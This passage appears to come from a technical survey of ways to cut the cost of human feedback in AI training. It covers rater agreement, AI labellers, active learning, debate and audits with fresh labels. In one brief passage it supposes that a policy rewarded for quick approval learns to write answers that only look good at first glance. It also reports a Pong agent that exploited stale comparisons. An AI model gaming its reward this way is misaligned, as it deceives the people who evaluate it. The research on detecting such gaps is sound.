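Here β is the slope of the line that best predicts slow judgements from fast ones. To find how accurate this estimate is, let σ² be the variance of the slow judgements and ρ their correlation with the fast ones. Each slow judgement has a part that the fast judgement predicts, with variance ρ²σ², and a remainder with variance (1 − ρ²)σ². The adjustment averages the predictable part over all N answers, while only the n slow judgements carry information about the remainder. The variance of the estimate is therefore about

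σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

If the fast judgements are all too generous by the same amount, the excess cancels out in the brackets, but errors in the slow judgements do not cancel. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers in survey sampling, causal inference and machine learning developed this idea independently. The machine-learning researchers used a model's predictions in place of the fast judgements.

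Now suppose that the developer has $10,000, and that a slow label costs $20 and a fast one $0.50.

| What the budget buys | Variance if ρ = 0.8 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 slow labels | 0.0020σ² | 0.0020σ² |
| 350 slow and 6,000 fast labels | 0.0011σ² | 0.0026σ² |

With the higher correlation, the mix is as accurate as about 880 slow labels, which would cost $17,600. With the lower one, it is as accurate as only about 380, so the developer would have done better to buy only slow labels.

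*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives a rule for the best split for a closely related estimator. Applied to this example with ρ = 0.8, the rule suggests about 410 slow labels and 3,500 fast ones, which is only slightly better than the mix in the table. It also leads to a break-even point. If r is the cost of a fast label divided by the cost of a slow one, some mix beats slow labels alone only when

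ρ > 2√r / (1 + r)

In the example, r is 1/40 and the correlation must exceed 0.31. A Politifact participant who used all the time available spent 16 times as long on the slow judgement as on the fast one, and at that ratio the correlation must exceed 0.47. For a five-hour judgement and a 30-second one, the correlation only needs to exceed 0.08, but a 30-second guess is probably also less correlated with the result of a five-hour investigation.

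A developer can improve the estimate further by choosing which answers get slow judgements. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of paying for a slow judgement should rise in proportion to the expected size of the quick judgement's error, up to a threshold above which the developer should always pay. The estimate then has to give more weight to the kinds of answer that were less likely to be selected.

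Predicting careful judgements from quick ones requires some way to guess where the quick ones will be wrong, and hesitation may be one clue. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this pattern to learn more from each choice. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 American adults which of two social media posts was more likely to break a platform's rules. Participants took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. Three AI models also wrote longer reasoning before answering in those cases, so Davidson suggests using the length of a model's reasoning to flag cases for human review.

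Estimating an average is easier than training a reward model, which has to score each answer separately. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) derives a break-even point for training with cheap labels that combine several quantities into one. Suppose raters could either score five aspects of an answer separately or give one overall score that weights them equally. If the two kinds of score are equally noisy, its theorem implies that the overall score is worth buying only if it is more than 25 times cheaper.

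The correlation can also change during training. Fast and slow approval might correlate at 0.8 on a model's early answers, but a model rewarded for fast approval may learn to write answers that only look good at first glance. If the correlation fell to 0.3, the mix that had nearly halved the variance would be worse than slow labels alone. The developer would have to keep collecting slow judgements of new answers to notice the drop.

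### What language models have changed

Pretraining largely solves the problem of having too few questions, because a language model can predict judgements of items that nobody has rated. The other two obstacles from 2018 have been harder to overcome.

Peer review is a good test, because reviewers have to read a long technical paper before they score it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) covers 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers compared one human reviewer's score with the average of the others, then did the same with a model's score. Agreement was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.835 for the human reviewer, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other models did worse than the human.

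This measure favours cautious scores, since a score near the middle is rarely far from the average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three models used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers. The models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but did not reproduce the higher ratings people gave to papers chosen for talks. Agreement with human scores also varies widely between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score on 50 papers, while another's had almost no correlation.

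It is still hard to predict what a particular person will say. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper. If reviewers share an overall view of each paper and otherwise differ at random, even a perfect prediction of that shared view would correlate with a single reviewer's score at only about 0.42. *Review Arcade* (2026) finds that, in the best case, models agree with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with each other, which is not a high standard.

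Another way to learn about individuals is to ask them about their values. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people spent an average of 18 minutes in a guided conversation about their values, then labelled 50 examples of moral dilemmas. Models that used the conversations predicted their labels with 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline. This result is promising, though the sample is tiny. The participants also spent only about 14 seconds on each label, so the experiment used careful reflection to predict quick judgements, which is the reverse of what Evans and colleagues wanted.

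Tests on PolitiFact itself have given mixed results for the 2018 hope that models could tell what is true. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict the site's verdicts on its six-point scale. Without outside help, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Reasoning before answering made little difference, and web search helped moderately. The best score rose to 0.90 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact articles, but those summaries included the verdicts, so in most cases the model only had to find the right article and copy a verdict that a person had already reached through slow research. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores may be out of date.

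Evans and colleagues also proposed modelling deliberation directly. Reward models that reason before giving a score now do this, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes one that can switch between quick scoring and longer reasoning. But *OSReward* (2026), which tests AI judges on tasks done with a computer, reports that longer reasoning improved the weakest judge by a few points and barely improved the strongest.

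Researchers need judgements from before and after deliberation to test whether models can predict how it changes people's minds. Deliberative polls provide both, because the organisers survey a representative group, give its members information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the average opinion often changes substantially.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They gave six language models the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents, and had the models play these people in discussions. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and 59.2% after three days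 of deliberation. With all six models, the simulated discussions ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. Support in the closest simulation was 49.1%, about ten points below the real result. Using the first survey's result as the prediction would have been wrong by only about two points.

The discussions also had little effect, since the final results were similar when each simulated person saw only their own earlier statements. The models' predictions improved when Jang and colleagues gave them each respondent's answers to the first survey, mostly because the models tended to repeat those answers. This fits the 2018 idea that a person's early answer helps predict the later one, but the researchers could not test it person by person because the poll's organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

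## Replacing most human labels with a model's predictions

People supply only a small share of the judgements in a modern training run, because a reward model scores most of the outputs. A developer who wants to buy even fewer human labels can ask people about only the most informative cases, have an AI rater label whole batches, or ask each person a narrower question. These methods save money by relying on predictions that nobody has checked.

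### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model has to output a number, but raters usually say only which of two answers is better. Most developers connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

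If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, a gap of three gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

During training, each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty, so surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones.

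The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a one-point gap in score, so A scores two points higher than C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A reward model that reads the text can also score answers that no rater has seen.

Comparisons also stay useful for longer than marks out of ten. A rater who gives an early model's best answer a 9 has almost no room to score better answers higher when the model improves. If the rater becomes stricter and would now give the same answer a 6, the old and new marks contradict each other. But a judgement that answer A is better than answer B still holds however good later answers become, and a few comparisons between old and new answers put both on the same scale. The formula uses only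 the differences between scores, so the scores have no ceiling. However, old comparisons contain little information about new kinds of answer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In tests with computer-generated labels, comparisons worked much better than scores for simulated robots, but neither was consistently better for video games.

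The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will almost never choose the worse of two options when their scores are far apart, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

### The 2017 experiment

The researchers, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, wanted an agent to learn a task without seeing its score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

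Three processes ran at the same time. The agent trained using the reward model's predictions as its reward. The system picked pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour and sent them to a contractor to compare. The system also retrained the reward model on all comparisons collected so far.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

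The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

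These savings depended on tasks that a person can judge at a glance. If each comparison had taken ten minutes, as in WebGPT, the labels for one Atari game would have taken more than 900 hours.

### Asking about the uncertain cases

Active learning gets more from each label by choosing which cases to ask people about. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew many candidate pairs, had each reward model predict the human's choice, and asked people about the pairs where the predictions varied most.

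Suppose three reward models give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person will prefer the first of two clips. At least two of them must be badly wrong, so a human label will help correct them. If all three give 50%, the clips are probably about equally good, and a label would add little.

Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagree did not reliably beat choosing them at random. In tests with computer-generated labels, it made performance worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and would ideally choose each question by how much its answer is expected to improve the result. Disagreement is a poor guide to that improvement if, for example, the reward models disagree most about strange behaviour that the agent will soon abandon.

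Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report much better results for a method that looks for mistakes in an AI rater's labels. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers in a dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method looks for pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the label it was trained on. Such a label conflicts with the general pattern and may be wrong.
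3. It reverses the labels with the strongest conflict and sends the next most doubtful ones to people.
4. The reward model retrains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look safest. The cycle then starts again.

With human labels for 6% of a dataset of chatbot conversations, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels on the chatbot conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the Reddit summaries.

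Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Labels | Chatbot conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

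However, Xu and colleagues had altered the "human" labels in this experiment. They first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that contradicted its predictions. They did this to remove mistakes, and training on the altered labels did produce a slightly better model. But it also removed many of the judgements that a reward model predicts poorly, which would normally limit how well predictions can replace human labels.

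The choice of cases also explains less of the gain than the comparison with random selection suggests. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor filtered out doubtful AI ones, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on the chatbot data only from 75.0% to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7% in the same test. Xu and colleagues describe the random baseline as simply adding human labels to the AI ones, so it's unclear how well random selection would have done with the same repetition and filtering.

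Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, on a few human labels and use it to label the rest of the data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the probe was trained on. In a small human evaluation, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons when one training algorithm was used, but did worse than the other model when a different algorithm was used.

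### What AI raters cost

An AI rater can replace people for most or all of the labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison cost one to two cents, which covered one model writing a conversation with two possible answers and another choosing between them. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic comparisons of helpfulness.

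Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used an AI judge to measure how often the models' answers beat a reference answer. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement in helpfulness, and results levelled off or fell with further spending. The best human dataset had little effect on helpfulness up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

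On summaries, synthetic data outperformed human data even with a budget of $13,000. With the Llama model, the best synthetic data led to a win rate of 72% and the best human data to 59%. Splitting the budget between the two led to win rates of only 52% to 56%.

Human data also varied in quality. Training on one dataset of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments made all three models worse. Votes partly reflect a comment's humour and visibility, and forum comments are unlike the answers people want from an assistant.

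The human and synthetic datasets contained different answers as well as different verdicts. Some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from the answers, so this result doesn't show that AI raters judge better than people. The final scores also came from an AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two team members on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

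Difficult comparisons can cost much more than $1.30 each. At $50 an hour, a ten-minute comparison costs about $8, so using AI raters would save even more money. But a weak AI rater is also more likely to be wrong on these comparisons.

A developer can divide the work according to how confident the AI rater is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap model and passes a comparison to a stronger one only if the first is not confident enough. The method gives a statistical guarantee of how often the verdicts will match human ones. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, it guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the comparisons. A developer could send the comparisons left without a verdict to human raters.

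### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Before replacing human raters with an AI rater, a developer needs some evidence that it is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether the model agrees with a group of human raters as well as a member of that group does. Requiring perfect agreement with the majority would be too strict, because individual people do not achieve it either.

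The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the others. Because AI labels are cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow the model to do slightly worse than the person, by up to 10 percentage points when the raters are crowdworkers and 20 when they are experts. The model passes if a statistical test shows that it does well enough against at least half of the people.

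Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other annotators 12 times, the person left out does so 15 times, and they tie 73 times. The model is 3 points behind. It clearly passes against this person with an allowance of 20 points, but not with an allowance of 10, because a sample of 100 leaves too much uncertainty. The developer would have to label more items.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. Almost all the models passed on four of the datasets, which included restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed when rating summaries or comparing chatbot conversations, the two tasks closest to the labelling used in RLHF. Two models passed on summaries after the team added four examples to the prompt.

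The original test is hard to apply to large labelling projects, where each worker may see only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave each label. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. The model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

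The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

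One image dataset had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The results are harder to interpret for preferences. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between people was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that compared AI outputs. When people agree this little, replacing one of them with a model does not lower agreement much. In simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed the test when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

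### Asking experts what the answer is not

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements that only rule out an answer.

Suppose a developer has a multiple-choice question with K options, each belonging to a different field. The developer chooses one of the K experts at random and asks whether the option in that expert's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out that option, and the developer then checks whether the model had chosen it.

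Let q be the share of "no" cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out option. This share makes the model look too good, because a wrong answer usually avoids that option as well. If the model's true accuracy is A, it is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the random choice of expert makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. The model therefore chooses the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1), so

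1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

The estimator is unbiased because the choice of expert is random. If the developer instead sent each case to the specialist whose field looked most relevant, the experts would mostly rule out tempting wrong answers. The model chooses those answers more often than other wrong answers, so the estimate would be too low.

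Each label is weak, so a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to match the precision of ordinary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. On medical abstracts, ordinary labels gave an accuracy of 70.4% and "no" labels alone gave 68.8%. A weighted average of the two gave 69.7% and varied least between runs. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, estimates based only on "no" labels were too noisy to be very useful. The team also used "no" labels to guide an automated search for better ways to combine language model calls, and the resulting systems beat several designed by hand.

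No experts took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" labels from the answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Experts make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect of those mistakes. In the four-option example, if experts wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 2% of the "no" cases, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options that divide neatly between fields, so it can't be used for most open-ended work.

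### How few judgements a debate can need

Debate can also save human effort, because the judge can settle a long argument by checking a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how small that part can be. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, under rules that always let an honest debater win.

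The main idea resembles the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, in which the debaters narrow a dispute down to one checkable fact. Alice writes out every step of a long computation, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then checks its result against its two inputs. If there are s steps, the number takes log₂ s bits to write and the check takes three more, so the judge reads

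log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. For a million million steps, it is about 43.

The same method works when the judge would normally need a long calculation to decide who won. Alice also writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to any mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem that debates of manageable length can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, though the exact number depends on the problem.

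They also prove that the judge cannot do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2^k places in total. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one, which takes at least about log₂ n reads.

These bits differ from human judgements. In the example, most of them only tell the judge where to look, and the judge makes a single simple check. One check would be little work for a human judge, but this one is a rule of logic that the judge applies without error. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions about human values a debate would need.

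*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to that problem, in which Bob has to search for the mistake and some steps depend on human judgement. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds meet that standard. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as support, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. With ten picks, he will find one at least 94% of the time.

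If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, she loses for relying on a fragile argument. That penalty seems reasonable when each step depends on uncertain human judgement, but with it, debate cannot settle a claim if every available argument for it is fragile.

The search takes many attempts when each piece of evidence needs its own debate. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, he finds the mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-level argument with 99 parts at each level, but far more than 20. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. To need fewer judgements, researchers would have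 to find and use some structure in how people judge.

These theorems give the number of queries needed to settle a question, but a model may need a great many debates before it learns to argue well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a known judge and ignored the problem of learning from it. They begin to develop a theory of that learning, including when the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

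### Checking the predictions with fresh labels

One objection to replacing human labels with predictions is that the predictions inherit the labellers' mistakes and become less reliable as the policy's outputs change. Christiano and colleagues saw predictions fail on new behaviour in the game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels came from the game's score and contained no human errors, so the failure came from relying on old comparisons.

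Having people label the cases a reward model is uncertain about gives only partial protection against its errors, because the model can be confidently wrong about something new. Sending people only the cases in which an AI rater has low confidence has the same limitation.

A developer can find such errors by having people judge a random sample of the newest outputs and comparing the judgements with the model's predictions. If a reward model used to agree with raters 80% of the time, 400 new comparisons are enough to estimate the current rate to within about four percentage points. At ten minutes each, these comparisons would take about 67 hours, whether the reward model had scored ten thousand outputs or ten million.

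Researchers can also use the sample to correct the overall results. Suppose an AI rater approves 80% of a new model's answers. In the sample, it approves 95% of the answers that people approve and 40% of those that people reject. If t is the true approval rate, then 0.95t + 0.40(1 − t) = 0.80, so t is about 73%. The sample has to be fresh, because the AI rater's error rates may change as the new model learns.

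Such an audit can only show where the predictions differ from the raters' judgements. If people and the AI rater are both too easily impressed by a confident tone, their verdicts will agree and the audit will miss the error. Omar and colleagues note that the same limitation applies to every test based on human labels. To find these errors, a developer needs either better judgements than those used in training, such as those of experts with time to investigate, or questions with known answers.

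## Random disagreement between raters and how to average it out

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently, perhaps because one skimmed a paragraph or misread the question. Such random errors vary from rater to rater, so a developer can reduce their effect by asking several people and combining their judgements. This works best when raters are usually right and make different mistakes, but it can do harm when they disagree because they want different things.

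### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers for harmful content:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater 1: harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
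| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each rater calls 90% of the answers acceptable, so they would agree often even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% in total. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

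A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. It is low because the raters agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called harmful. If both labels had been equally common, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

When raters choose between two answers, they usually pick each one about half the time, so they would agree close to 50% of the time by chance. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

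### How often raters agree

In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), raters who chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post agreed with each other 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates for a much wider range of tasks. The raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test did so 77% of the time.

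Newer datasets show no clear improvement in agreement between raters. Average agreement was 67% in *HREF* (2024), which collected four human judgements per item, and close to 80% on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

Some datasets have much higher figures, but only after filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people rate how much better one answer was than another. Weighted kappa was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest ratings for each item and dropped items where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also dropped items with no overall preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 after similar filtering in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. These figures are a poor measure of how often raters agree, since keeping the closest ratings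 would raise kappa even if everyone had guessed.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical rater in the PRISM dataset of chatbot conversations gave clearly different scores to more than half of the pairs with similar prompts, though similar prompts can sometimes deserve different scores.

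Raters' inconsistency limits how often they can agree with each other. Suppose everyone has a stable preference between two options but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. A person would then repeat a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two people with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of around 70% therefore doesn't prove that raters have different preferences.

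### Majority voting

Suppose five raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84%. With 25 raters it is 98%. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time and a majority of 25 only 31% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

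Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels for each comparison, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to what independent errors would produce. If raters and researchers are each wrong about 17% of the time, any two of them will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters will agree with a researcher 78% of the time. However, this test can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share.

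Voting also helps less when some items are much harder than others. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 25% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those items contain a tempting mistake. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right only 76% of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard items.

### When raters make the same mistakes

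Raters who read the same instructions or come from the same background may make similar mistakes. To see what this costs, suppose each of n ratings has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.2, 25 raters are worth 25/5.8, or about 4. Hiring more people hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is 5. Finding raters whose mistakes are less alike helps more. If r fell to 0.1, the same 25 people would be worth about 7.

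*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of nine AI judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one item if their errors had been independent. The correlation may be lower for people, but a developer can measure it only on questions with known answers.

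Raters may pick up shared habits from the labelling company they work for. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one company mostly gave strong verdicts, while those from another, who worked on the multilingual questions, more often gave hedged ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest the first company may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

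### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. It works as follows:

1. For each item, use the share of votes for each label as a first guess at the probability that the label is correct.
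2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key. Estimate how common each label is, and how often each rater gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probabilities for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Chloe 58% of the time, while Ben and Chloe agree 52% of the time. There are two possible labels, and each person is equally accurate on both. If errors are independent, two raters with accuracies p and q agree with probability a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

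2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes Ana and 0.04 for Ben and Chloe. Multiplying Ana's two equations and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for Ana, so her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for Ben and for Chloe. If Ana chooses one label and the other two choose the other, the odds in favour of Ana's label are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, assuming that the labels are equally common. The method therefore gives Ana's label, while a majority vote would give the other one.

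The same agreement rates would fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% with every answer reversed, so the method works only if raters are mostly right.

This method also fails when raters' errors are correlated. Suppose Ben and Chloe are still right only 60% of the time but have learned the same faulty rule, so they agree 90% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 95% for each of them and 59% for Ana. The estimates are also unreliable if raters have few items in common. Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single rater, but took 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to compare raters.

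A reward model can include a similar estimate of each rater's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by the rater's reliability, β. A one-point difference counts as two points for a rater with β = 2, and a rater with β = 0 is guessing, so the value of a new comparison depends partly on who makes it.

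### Weighting by confidence

If raters' errors are independent and the two labels are equally common, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the vote is right. This is 2.2 for a rater with 90% accuracy and 0.4 for one with 60% accuracy, so one vote from the more accurate rater should outweigh five votes from raters with 60% accuracy. A developer can also ask raters how sure they are of each answer and use that as p. But people who say they are 90% sure may be right only 70% of the time, which would give overconfident raters too much influence.

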